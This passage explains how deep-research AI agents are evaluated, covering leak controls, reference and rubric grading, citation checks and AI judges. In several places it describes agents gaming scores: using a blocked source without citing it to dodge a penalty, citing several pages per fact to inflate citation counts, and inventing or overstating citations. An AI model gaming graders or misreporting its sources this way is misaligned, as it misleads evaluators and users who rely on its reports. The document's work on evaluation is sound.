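Each of the common remedies addresses only part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it can catch or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book control | Answers the model already knows | Leaked pages, and vague memories that guide a search |
| Private tasks | Copies of the test in training data or on the web | Public documents that contain the same facts |
| Blocked source pages | Known copies of the answer | Reposts, quotations and paraphrases |
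| Search logs | Leaked pages that the agent opened | Answers from memory |

A closed-book control, which tests the model without search, costs little to run and is most useful when its results are examined question by question. An evaluator can report accuracy separately for the questions the model failed in that test. This accuracy measures research better than the total score does, although the model may have failed some of those questions by bad luck.

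Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that a private test set prevents only one of five kinds of leak, exposure to the questions themselves during training. The model may still have read the documents behind the questions, learned how an event ended, or become familiar with the type of question, and it may find the answer during the test. Agents that use live search also send parts of private questions to outside search companies.

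Blocking works best when the designers know exactly which page reveals the answer. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) bases its criteria on expert-written reports. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), the benchmark scores a criterion −1 if the sentence that supports it cites a blocked source article. This discourages open copying, but an agent could escape the penalty by using the article without citing it.

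To keep agents from finding leaked datasets, *Glasseek* (2026) blocks sites known to host benchmarks and any address containing a benchmark's name. Han and colleagues warn that no single filter is enough, because copies appear elsewhere. Blocking all of GitHub would also remove a legitimate source for many programming questions.

*ForecastGym* (2026) found that the date filters of all the search providers it tested leaked, as Google's does. When Gemini used search results from one of them, Exa, its forecasts were far more accurate than a prediction market's, which strongly suggests that the results contained the outcomes.

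Search logs can show whether a leak reached a particular agent, which inspecting the benchmark cannot. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to record such leaks with each score, and to write "unknown" where they cannot tell. Evaluators will often have to write "unknown" for commercial agents. Gemini Deep Research, for example, provides the addresses it visited and summaries of the pages, but shows little of the search itself.

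When a log shows a leaked answer, the evaluator can block the page that contains it and run the question again. Publishing both scores would let readers see how much the leak affected the result.

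## How is a report graded when there is no single right answer?

A clean search log can show that an agent did its own research, but not that it wrote a good report. Evaluators can grade a short answer against an answer key. They grade an open-ended report by comparing it with another report on the same question, checking it against a rubric, or measuring how much of what is known about the subject it covers.

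Suppose the bicycle maker asks what an amended battery rule in one country means for its business, and an agent returns this short report:

> The amended rule applies from March 1 and requires a new label on every charger, according to the regulator's notice. It also covers bicycles that customers already own. Some insurers no longer cover warehouses that store uncertified batteries.

The second sentence is false, because the rule covers only new bicycles. The third is true and useful, but the test's designers did not think of it. The report also leaves out the transition period, during which the company can keep selling bicycles with old safety certificates. The grading method determines how much each of these affects the score.

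### Comparison with a reference report

A reference report is the standard against which an evaluator compares other reports. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, use one for each of their 100 tasks, in a method called RACE. In early experiments, an AI judge tended to give every report a high score when it read them one at a time. With RACE, it reads each report alongside the reference:

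1. The judge reads the task and sets weights for four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE averages the weights.
2. For each dimension, the judge writes criteria that suit the task and gives them weights as well.
3. It scores both reports on every criterion.
4. RACE combines the scores into one total for each report and calculates the relative score:

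relative score = report / (report + reference)

A score of 0.5 means that the two reports are equally good. These are possible scores out of 10 for the battery report:

| Dimension | Weight | Report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 7 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.3 | 9 | 6 |
| Instruction-following | 0.2 | 7 | 7 |
| Readability | 0.2 | 8 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 7.8 | 7.0 |

The relative score is 7.8 / (7.8 + 7.0) ≈ 0.527, so the report is slightly better than the reference. If the judge had given comprehensiveness a weight of 0.5 and insight 0.1, both reports would have totalled 7.4, for a relative score of 0.5. In practice, the weights seem to matter little. When Du and colleagues removed them all, RACE and human experts preferred the same report in 71.1% of pairs, compared with 71.3% with the weights. Removing the reference lowered this to 66.6%.

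The choice of reference has a larger effect on the score. The same report would get 0.565 against a reference with a total of 6.0, and 0.479 against one with a total of 8.5. On a single task, a new reference can change which of two reports wins only if it changes the reports' own totals. This may happen because the judge sees the reference when scoring each report.

The formula also narrows the range of scores. A perfect report would get only 10/17, or 0.588, against a reference with a total of 7.0. Du and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences instead of the scores themselves.

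The reference reports came from Google's deep research agent as it was in April 2025. In the original test, that agent scored 48.9 (RACE multiplies the results by 100), ahead of OpenAI's at 47.0 and Perplexity's at 42.3. An agent would be expected to score near 50 when compared with reports from the same product. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that this kind of grading is circular, because AI systems write both the criteria and the reference with limited human oversight.

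The references have not changed since. In September 2026, the Chinese company Meituan tested its own agent against others for the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*. Its agent scored 55.3, ChatGPT's 55.0, Claude's 53.4 and Gemini's 50.2. A score of 55.3 means the agent's total was roughly 23% above the reference's. That is progress over an agent from April 2025, but it doesn't measure how close the reports come to an expert's.

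The battery report might lose no points for the false sentence about bicycles already sold, since accuracy is not one of RACE's four dimensions. The judge might catch the mistake if the reference states the rule correctly. Du and colleagues check citations separately, with a method called FACT, but the false sentence has no citation.

RACE can give more credit for the finding about insurers. The judge writes its criteria before reading any report, but some may be broad enough to cover the finding, such as whether the report identifies practical consequences for the company. The finding could then raise the insight score by an amount the judge chooses.

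A longer report can be more comprehensive, but it may lose points for readability. Meituan's agent scored highest of the four on comprehensiveness, at 56.2, but its readability score of 50.0 was lower than those of ChatGPT's and Claude's agents.

### Weighted rubrics

Sharma and colleagues grade without a reference report. Their benchmark, ResearchRubrics, has 101 requests, each with its own rubric of 20 to 43 criteria weighted from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5 are for things a report fails without, smaller positive weights are for things that improve it, and negative weights are for faults, such as false statements or digressions.

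An AI judge marks each criterion as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). The score is:

score = sum of (weight × mark) for all criteria / sum of the positive weights

A small rubric for the battery report might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Satisfied? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the amended rule applies from March 1 | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains the transition period for old certificates | 3 | No | 0 |
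| Cites the regulator's notice | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Claims that the rule covers bicycles already sold | −4 | Yes | −4 |

A report meets a negative criterion by making the mistake it describes, and loses points for it. Suppose a report meets criteria worth 5 and 2 points, misses one worth 3, and loses 4 points for a false sentence. Its score is (5 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.3. Without the false sentence, it would be 0.7.

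A single total can hide which parts failed. A report that left out the start date but got everything else right would score (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5. That is higher than 0.3, although the report doesn't tell the company when it has to comply. Sharma and colleagues therefore classify criteria with weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, as mandatory and analyze failures on them separately. They point out that a score of 60% may mean a report has dangerous gaps, or only that it lacks polish.

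Partial credit also raises the total scores, but it didn't change the ranking of these three agents in the 2025 test. Gemini's agent scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it, OpenAI's scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's scored 56.6% and 48.7%. Newer agents score higher. Meituan reports 79.8% for its own agent and 74.2% for ChatGPT's, both with partial credit.

The insurance finding earns no points under the small rubric, because no criterion mentions it. If the rubric penalized digressions, the finding could even lower the score. Sharma and colleagues reduce this problem by adding criteria for information that a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Agents often leave this information out. These omissions and failures to combine information from several sources together made up 45% to 50% of all failures. But the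 rubric's author still has to think of each item in advance.

Longer reports tend to satisfy more criteria. For Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, the correlation between length and score was 0.24 to 0.28, so length accounts for about 6% to 8% of the variation in scores. Sharma and colleagues think that longer reports mostly contain more information, but they cannot rule out that the judge favors length. To settle this, researchers would have to vary a report's length without changing its information.

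*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, uses almost the same formula but gives no partial credit and limits scores to between 0% and 100%. It also reports an unweighted pass rate, in which a report passes a negative criterion by avoiding the mistake. The battery report passes two of the four criteria, so its pass rate is 50%, while its weighted score is 30%. An agent that returned only blank pages would still pass about 11% of the benchmark's criteria, because 415 of the 3,934 are negative.

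*DRACO* can deduct 500 points for a dangerous medical recommendation, while no single criterion earns more than 20. One such mistake can therefore reduce a task's score to zero, however good the rest of the report is. This seems reasonable for medical advice, because a good summary of the literature does not make up for a harmful dose.

### Who writes the criteria?

The formulas for weighted rubrics are similar, but benchmarks differ a lot in where their criteria come from.

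| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Who writes the criteria, and from what |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (Du et al.) | 100 | A new set for each task | An AI judge, from the request |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 | People with a strong technical background, without AI help, on subjects they know |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 132 | 9,430 | An AI model, from experts' articles, with human revision |
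| *DRACO* | 100 | 3,934 | 26 professionals from various fields, with AI help |
| *DEER* | 50 | The same 101 for every task | A panel of experts, from 80 existing standards for reports |

For DeepResearch Bench II, Li and colleagues started with 132 reviews and institutional reports that experts had written over weeks or months. An AI model extracted criteria from each article and rejected any that the article did not support. Human annotators then split up compound criteria and removed duplicates. Finally, specialists spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria, or about two and a half minutes on each.

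Each criterion contains the answer, so the judge can look for it in the report without knowing the subject. The drawback is that one article's author determines what counts as a good report. In January 2026, no system satisfied half of the criteria, and Li and colleagues concluded that agents were still far behind human experts. Scores have since risen a little. Meituan's agent reached 51.4%, and Mercor, which keeps a leaderboard for the benchmark by Li and colleagues, lists a top score of 56.1% on 130 tasks.

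These scores do not measure very well how far agents are behind human experts. The original article would get nearly full marks because the criteria are drawn from it. A second expert who wrote about the same question independently would choose some different facts and lose points. To measure the gap, researchers would have to grade such a second report with the same criteria.

The breakdown of the scores supports this caution. Li and colleagues sort their criteria into information recall, analysis and presentation. In Meituan's tests, four agents met 42% to 46% of the recall criteria, 51% to 61% of the analysis criteria and 81% to 87% of the presentation criteria. The agents lost most of their points by leaving out particular facts. Some of those facts were surely essential, but others may have been one author's choice.

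The tasks in *DRACO* come from Perplexity's users. The company sampled 1,000 difficult requests from September and October 2025 that were followed by signs of user dissatisfaction. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific, and a filter kept those for which several experts would probably agree on what makes a good answer. A lawyer, doctor, financial analyst or other professional then spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting each rubric with AI help, and a second expert reviewed it.

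Next, Perplexity ran its own agent on each task. If the agent scored above 90%, as it did on about 45% of the tasks, Perplexity sent the rubric back to its author. The benchmark's difficulty is therefore partly a design choice, and a score of 70% doesn't mean a report contains 70% of what the user needs. Perplexity's agent came first with 70.5%, compared with 59.0% for Google's. The 90% rule is unlikely to explain this lead, since it sent back rubrics on which Perplexity's agent did well. But the requests came from Perplexity's own users, and the company ran the test.

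According to *DEER*, task-specific rubrics have another weakness. If an AI model writes new criteria for every task, they may not cover what matters, and scores on different tasks do not measure the same thing. *DEER* therefore applies the same 101 criteria to every report. Some concern whether a required component is present, and others how well the agent executed it. For each task, a specialist also lists the content that an adequate report should contain, to guide the judge.

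A fixed rubric makes it easier to diagnose an agent's general weaknesses, and general criteria for the quality of analysis leave some room for unexpected findings. But when Du and colleagues replaced RACE's task-specific criteria with fixed ones, agreement with human experts fell from 71.3% to 68.3%. This is weak evidence against the design of *DEER*, because their fixed criteria were different from *DEER*'s and came without a specialist's guidance.

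### Coverage of a knowledge tree

DRBench Pro has 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks, far more than any of these benchmarks, because Huang and colleagues turn links between Wikipedia articles into criteria automatically. They start from an article, such as the one on the Cray-1 supercomputer, and follow its links for up to three steps. Claude Opus 4.8 chooses 50 links from the first article and at most five from each later one, which produces a tree of about 1,500 subjects.

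Each task uses ten of the main branches. Claude writes a natural request about their common theme and, for every link, one criterion that checks whether the report covers the relationship between the two subjects. A task has about 306 criteria, and the agent sees only the request.

A simple count of satisfied criteria cannot distinguish a report that touches on everything from one that examines a few subjects closely. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate breadth and depth separately. Both calculations start at the ends of the branches, where a link counts as 1 if the report covers it and 0 if not, and work back toward the root. For every other link:

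breadth = 0.6 × (1 if the report covers this link, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × average breadth of the links below it

depth = 0.25 × (1 if the report covers this link, otherwise 0) + 0.75 × combined depth of the links below it × (1 if the report covers this link, otherwise 0.75)

The combined depth is a weighted average in which the deepest link counts most, the next deepest counts half as much, and so on. For the whole report, breadth is the plain average of the main branches and depth is their weighted average. The overall score is the square root of breadth × depth.

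Suppose the tree for the battery report has two main branches, the amended rule and transport rules. The charger label and the transition period are below the amended rule, and limits on air freight are below transport rules. The report covers the amended rule and the label, which account for two of the tree's five links.

- Breadth: the first branch gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the second gets 0, so the average is 0.4.
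- Depth: the label and the transition period have a combined depth of (1 + 0.5 × 0) / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. The first branch gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.75 and the second gets 0, so the report gets (0.75 + 0.5 × 0) / 1.5 = 0.5.
- Overall: √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.45.

Another report might mention the amended rule and the transport rules without any details. It also covers two of the five links, but its breadth is 0.6, its depth 0.25 and its overall score 0.39.

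This way of counting agrees more closely with human ratings than a simple count does. Three experts rated 72 reports, six for each of 12 tasks. The average rank correlation with their overall ratings was 0.83 for the final measure and 0.60 for the share of satisfied criteria. Separate scores for depth and breadth also show how agents differ. Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's agent score almost the same on depth, 53.7% and 54.1%, but on breadth Grok scores 49.1% and Perplexity's agent only 40.0%.

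The insurance finding gets no credit on this benchmark unless Wikipedia contains the link and Claude selected it. The false sentence does not lower the score, because the benchmark gives credit for coverage and has no penalties.

The scores measure coverage, but about 80% of the criteria concern links three steps from the starting article, and many good reports would leave such details out. Claude Opus 5, which has the top score, averaged 5,273 words per report. At that length, a report with full marks would have about 17 words for each of the 306 relationships and might be hard to read.

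The choice of links also affects scores. Huang and colleagues used a different model, Kimi K2.6, to rebuild the trees, requests and criteria for ten tasks. Claude Opus 5's average fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points. Claude Opus 5 still ranked first among the four models tested, but the benchmark may favor it slightly when another Claude model selects the knowledge.

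Length affects coverage more clearly here than in ResearchRubrics. Huang and colleagues ran seven models with the same tools and workflow. Apart from one tie, the longer a model's reports were, the higher its coverage, from Gemma 4 31B (630 words, 32.0%) to Qwen3.8 Max (2,302 words, 47.9%). They then repeated 24 of the tasks with a target of 1,200 words. Qwen's score dropped from 49.1% to 43.3%, while Gemma's rose from 32.1% to 34.0% as its reports got longer. The gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 17 points to 11, although some models missed the target by hundreds of words.

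However, a longer report does not always cover more. Among agents with their own search tools, Grok 4.5 scored 51.0% on coverage with 1,732 words, while Perplexity's agent scored 46.1% with 8,987.

### How rubrics age

The rubric for the battery report has a criterion worth 5 points for stating that the rule applies from March 1. Suppose the regulator later postpones the rule to June 1. A report that gives the new date, cites the notice and makes no false claims now scores 2/10 = 0.2, while an otherwise identical report with the outdated date scores 0.7.

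DeepResearch Bench II is vulnerable to this problem because Li and colleagues require every criterion to contain the actual answer, with exact values and permitted margins of error for numbers. This requirement also makes reports easy to grade. A typical criterion requires a report to state that a quantity rose from one value to another between two given years. If a statistics office revises one of the values, or the agent uses a newer series, the report may fail the criterion even though it is better than the article behind it, and the judge then gives it zero, the same score as a report that does not mention the subject.

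A reference report from April 2025 contains no later developments, so a current report may look more comprehensive beside it and score higher. But the judge might also treat the reference as correct where the two disagree. Either way, the score depends partly on how much has changed since April 2025, which varies by task.

Developers also use rubrics in training, so outdated criteria can affect the agents themselves. In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model partly on rubric scores, and its score on ResearchRubrics rose from 33.0% to 50.3%. If such rubrics reward old values, training may teach agents to prefer those values.

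### Keeping criteria valid

The simplest remedy is to put a date in the request. One DeepResearch Bench II task, cited as an example in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, is to review methods for managing investment portfolios up to April 2024. Criteria from an article of that time remain fair, and an agent that leaves out a method from 2025 has followed the instructions. *DRACO* also adds time ranges, mainly to make requests broader. For example, it turns a request about Nvidia's finances into one about its finances from 2022 to 2025.

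A date does not protect against later corrections to old figures. As with a frozen copy of the web, the evaluator also learns little about whether the agent would notice a recent change, such as a postponement last week.

Designers can also choose subjects that rarely change. Most of the starting articles in DRBench Pro are historical, such as those on the Lindbergh kidnapping and the Taiping Rebellion. *DEER* bases its tasks on expert-level exam questions, many of which concern established concepts and theories. Its 101 general criteria should stay valid longer than criteria that contain specific facts, although the specialists' lists of required content may need updates. Choosing stable subjects suits tests of analysis and coverage, but it excludes requests like the bicycle maker's.

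For those requests, the criterion can describe the evidence instead of the value. "States that the rule applies from March 1" becomes "gives the start date in the regulator's latest notice and links to that notice." The new wording stays valid after the postponement. But to grade the report, the judge now has to open the notice, check the date and make sure no newer notice exists. If it skipped these steps, it would have to rely on its own memory, which may contain the old date.

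Looser wording, as in the LiveResearchBench checklists, avoids this work but can let an outdated figure pass. For current facts, a criterion about evidence seems best, as long as the judge can search the web. For historical facts, a criterion that states the exact value is cheaper and easier to verify.

A benchmark can use both kinds. Its designers could mark each criterion that contains a fact that may change and recheck only those criteria before a new round of tests, which should take far less than the 400 hours of expert review behind DeepResearch Bench II. They would also need to keep the old versions of the criteria, so that they can grade each saved report against the facts at the time it was written.

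## How are a report's citations checked?

A judge has to open the page a report cites to decide whether the report gives the latest start date for the battery rule. In a citation check, the judge opens the cited page for every cited statement in the report.

### FACT

FACT, the citation check that Du and colleagues built for DeepResearch Bench, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the AI judge. It has four steps:

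1. The judge extracts each statement that has a citation and pairs it with the address of the cited page.
2. It removes duplicates. If several statements with the same address give exactly the same fact, it keeps one.
3. Software fetches the text of each page.
4. The judge decides whether the text contains enough evidence for the statement, and answers "support" or "not support".

FACT then calculates two scores:

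citation accuracy = average, over all tasks, of (supported pairs / all pairs)

effective citations = supported pairs in all tasks / number of tasks

A report with 20 pairs, of which 15 are supported, has a citation accuracy of 75% and 15 effective citations. A report with five pairs, all supported, has an accuracy of 100% but only five effective citations. If the same agent wrote both, the agent's accuracy is the average of the two, 87.5%, and it averages 10 effective citations per task. A report without citations counts as 0%.

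The same contrast appeared in the original test of 16 systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had one of the highest accuracies, 94.0%, but only 9.8 effective citations per task, and its reports got the lowest quality score. Google's deep research agent had an accuracy of 81.4% and 111.2 effective citations per task. An agent can raise its accuracy by citing only what is easy to support. It can raise its number of effective citations by citing more, and could even cite three pages for each fact, since FACT removes duplicates only when the address is the same. Yu and colleagues still used both measures in 2026.

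Du and colleagues compared the judge with people on 100 pairs and found that it agreed with them on 96% of the pairs they considered supported and 92% of the rest. At those rates, a true accuracy of 75% would be measured as 74% (0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.08), so the judge's mistakes would barely change the score. A bigger limitation is that "support" covers only part of what makes a citation good.

### Five questions about one citation

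Suppose the battery report cites a trade magazine for the March 1 start date. The citation can fail in five ways.

| Question | Example of a failure | What the checker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the page exist? | The agent invented a plausible address on the magazine's site | Open the link and, if it is dead, look for an archived copy |
| Does it say this? | The article gives the year but not the date | Compare the claim with the text |
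| Is it the original source? | The magazine took the date from the regulator's notice | Trace the claim to where it first appeared |
| Is it reliable? | The magazine often confuses draft rules with final ones | Assess the publisher and its evidence |
| Is it still current? | The regulator has since postponed the rule | Search for a newer notice |

A single score often combines the answers to several of these questions. For example, if a checker counts dead links as unsupported, an agent may have low accuracy because it invented URLs, misread real pages, or cited pages that later disappeared, and each problem needs a different fix.

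### Invented and dead links

Rao and colleagues checked only whether cited pages exist, and classed dead links without an archived copy as invented. Across their ten models and agents, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% were invented by this definition. The pooled share of invented links was 10.7% for the two deep research agents, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. Google's agent accounts for the gap, since the share for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%, lower than for six of the eight ordinary models.

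*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate of invented links in everyday use, at 1% to 2% of those cited. The researchers collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sorted the cited links into categories based on Rao and colleagues' work. The models were mostly newer and the answers were shorter than research reports, so comparing the two studies does not show how much agents have improved.

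Some of the "invented" links in the newer study came from search results. Search engines normally return pages that exist, so at least some of these links probably pointed to real pages that the archive had missed. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but gaps in the archive push those rates up.

Developers can easily fix most dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

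### Working links that do not support the claim

A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scored whether links worked, whether pages were relevant and whether they supported the facts cited, for 14 models on 130 requests from DeepResearch Bench (Du et al.) and BrowseComp. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the facts in only 47.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on factual support, at 76.8%.

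Many citations support only part of a claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, an AI judge examined 4,649 citations that three models made to real papers. It found full support in 37.4%, partial support in 46.7% and none in 15.9%. Accuracy here would be 84% if a method with only two verdicts, like FACT, counted partial support as support, and 37% if it didn't.

Partial support often means the agent has overstated its source. For example, a notice might require a new label on chargers sold with bicycles, while the report says every charger needs one. In EverydayBench, Huang, Wang and colleagues found that even the best agents lost most of their points on research, often because they claimed more than the cited page supported.

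Onweller and colleagues also tested whether longer searches help. They raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, and the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained relevant and nearly all still worked. They attribute the drop to information overload, which is plausible, but their method may explain part of it. They compare each claim with one cited page at a time, so a claim that combines information from several pages can be marked unsupported even when the pages together support it. An agent that reads more pages will probably make more such claims.

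### Claims with several citations or none

Suppose the battery report says that this is the regulator's third amendment in two years, and cites all three notices. The notices prove the claim only when read together, so FACT would record three unsupported pairs. This is a serious flaw in a test of deep research, because combining sources is much of what customers pay for.

*LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 web search tasks. For each item in an answer, the judge reads all the pages cited for it and decides whether together they show that the item meets the task's conditions. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that agents link every key claim to specific evidence, record how that evidence supports it, and show contradictions between sources. This would make it easier to check whether several sources together support a claim.

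Claims without a citation are a different problem, because FACT never examines them. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, include them by comparing every statement in an answer with every source it lists. Suppose the short battery report from the previous section lists three sources but cites only the regulator's notice:

| Statement | Regulator's notice | Trade magazine | Insurer's page |
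|---|---|---|---|
| The rule applies from March 1 and requires a new label | Cited, supports | Supports | No support |
| It covers bicycles that customers already own | No support | No support | No support |
| Some insurers no longer cover warehouses with uncertified batteries | No support | No support | Supports |

The report's citation accuracy is 100% because its only citation is accurate, even though its second statement is false. DeepTRACE adds two measures that catch problems citation accuracy misses. Citation thoroughness is the share of supporting links between statements and sources that the report cites, which is 1/3 here. The share of unsupported statements is also 1/3, because no listed source supports the second statement.

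An uncited claim may still come from a page the agent found. Amani and colleagues split chatbot answers into single claims and looked for support in all the search results. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only in uncited pages, and at least 15% to 20% had no support in any of the results. In ChatGPT's answers, claims backed by the citation next to them scored 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.33 for those backed only by uncited pages and 2.84 for those without support. So a missing citation is often just poor attribution, but a claim with no support in the search results is more likely to be wrong.

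### An audit of commercial products

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used DeepTRACE to audit public AI search and research products in August 2025. They put 303 questions to nine systems through the products' own websites. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 then judged whether each source supported each statement. These are the results for the five deep research products:

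| Product | Sources listed per answer | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| You.com | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |

Listing many sources did not mean that a report's statements were well supported. You.com listed the most sources but left two thirds of them uncited, and three quarters of its relevant statements had no support.

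The exact error rates are doubtful. On 100 checks, the judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's. Some results are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's answers had about six citations each, of which three or four were accurate, yet almost none of the relevant statements had support. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belong to statements that the judge marked as irrelevant to the question.

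The choice of method can reverse a ranking. In FACT, Perplexity's agent scored 90.2% for accuracy in spring 2025 and OpenAI's scored 78.0%. In DeepTRACE, a few months later, Perplexity's scored 58.0% and OpenAI's scored 79.1%. The products had changed in the meantime, and the questions and judges also differed. Citation error rates from different studies are therefore a poor basis for choosing a product.

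### Original, reliable and current sources

Evaluators rarely check whether an agent cites the original source, but they can when they know in advance what that source should be. In EverydayBench's task about studio rentals, the rent and move-in date must come from a listing page that the property controls, not a copy on another site. A rubric for the battery report could similarly require a citation to the regulator's notice.

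Reliability is harder to check automatically. A site's popularity is a poor measure of its authority. Amani and colleagues found that chatbots tend to cite sites that rank high on Tranco, a list of popular websites, which the researchers describe as a preference for authoritative sources. But Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sites in the search results of ChatGPT and Grok, and a small country's battery regulator may be the best source on its own rules even if few people visit its site.

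To find out whether a notice is still current, the checker has to search for a newer one, because an outdated notice may stay online unchanged. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows extra searches only for claims that could affect the verdict on a report. Its system opens the cited pages first and then, if necessary, runs a limited search for other evidence. This takes less work than investigating every sentence. The evaluator should still record citation support and truth separately. If the cited page does not give the start date but another page confirms it, the claim is true but the citation does not support it.

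### Live pages, saved pages and archives

When a page changes after the agent has read it, the result of a citation check depends on which version the checker uses.

| Version | What the check measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The live page, fetched again | Whether a reader can confirm the claim now | Blames the agent for later changes |
| The page saved during the run | Whether the report is faithful to what the agent read | Cannot show that the claim has become outdated |
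| A copy from a web archive | Whether the page existed and what it said on the date of the copy | Many pages have no copy from the right date |

Suppose the agent read the regulator's page in January, and in February the regulator changed the date on it from March 1 to June 1. A report that says March 1 passes a check against the saved page and fails one against the live page. The agent read the page correctly, but the customer now needs a new report. If the January report had said June 1, the results would be reversed, and a checker with only the live page would credit the agent for a date that wasn't on the page when the agent read it.

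Checking a claim against both versions of the page lets evaluators tell an agent's mistakes from later changes to the page. If neither version supports the claim, the agent probably misread the page or cited the wrong one. Evaluators who check only the live page cannot tell the difference, which is why the 7.6-point drop in EverydayBench was hard to interpret.

To save the version of a page that the agent read, evaluators need access to what the agent's tools returned. They have this access when they run the agent themselves, but usually not when they test a commercial product. Without it, they can fetch the cited pages as soon as the report is finished, although a site may serve them a different page from the one it served the agent. For old reports, they can use a web archive, but they need a copy from close to the date of the run.

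Some evaluators check the report against the agent's notes instead of the cited pages. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare the report's sentences with the research plan, the short notes written by the agent's assistants and a list of the sources they verified, without needing to open any links. This can show whether the final writer distorted the notes, and it still works after the pages have changed. But if an assistant misread a source, a sentence that repeats the mistake will pass.

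Liu and colleagues fetch the live cited pages to decide whether an answer is right. To trace mistakes, they use a saved record of the search results, page content and tool failures that the agent received, without going back to the web. This record may show, for example, that the agent saw the right date before it wrote the wrong one. They caution that it cannot show when the agent first committed to the error.

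### Pages that the checker cannot open

A checker that cannot open a page cannot determine whether the page supports the claim, so the verdict should be "unverified", as in EverydayBench, rather than "false". Rao and colleagues used a real browser to check 600 links that their software could not classify, and 89% led to pages that were online, though some of those pages blocked visitors.

Counting pages that block automated checks as failures can also penalize good sources. In Rao and colleagues' test, the sites that refused automated visitors were mostly academic publishers, so an agent that cited journals would score lower than one that cited open blogs. Reddit also restricts automated checks, and GPT-5.1 cited it often. Rao and colleagues counted its Reddit links as working after checking some by hand, which gave the model a dead-link rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as dead would have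 raised the rate to 26.7%.

Evaluators handle pages that they cannot open in different ways. Onweller and colleagues count blocked pages and paywalls as links that do not work, while Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of pages that they could not read. Suppose a report has 20 pairs of a claim and a cited page, of which 15 are supported, two are unsupported and three involve pages that the checker cannot open. Its citation accuracy is 15/20 = 75% if the three count as failures and 15/17 ≈ 88% if they are left out. An evaluator who leaves them out is assuming that the three pages would support their claims as often as the others do.

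It is more honest to report a range, here from 75% to 90%. Liu and colleagues do something similar with two scores:

Answer Score = correct items / required items

Upper Score = (correct items + unverifiable items) / required items

Neither score can exceed 100%. If a task requires five battery rules and the agent gives three correct ones and two that the judge cannot verify, its Answer Score is 60% and its Upper Score is 100%.

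An item counts as unverifiable only if the judge could read none of the pages cited for it and access problems were the only reason. Items with missing, invented or irrelevant citations count as incorrect, so an agent cannot raise its Upper Score by making up addresses. But the rule is too strict when an item depends on two pages and only one opens. If the necessary evidence is on the blocked page, the judge marks the item incorrect without seeing that evidence. Such an item should also count as unverifiable, unless the page that opened contradicts it.

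## How far can AI judges be trusted to grade reports?

Citation checks and rubrics both rely on an AI judge to read reports and pages correctly. The simplest method is to show the judge a report and ask for a single score. Wang and colleagues, who built LiveResearchBench, tried this using a 1-to-5 scale with descriptions, and the judge agreed with people less than half the time. For scales such as 0 to 10, they reported agreement below 60%, even with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. The judges tended to form a favorable overall impression, justify it in general terms and stop looking for errors.

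### DeepEval's separate protocols

Their grading suite, DeepEval, instead divides the work into six narrower jobs.

| What it grades | What the judge does | Reported agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Answers yes or no to each item on the task's checklist | 100% |
| Presentation | Answers ten fixed yes-or-no questions, for example about spelling and the reference list | 98.3% |
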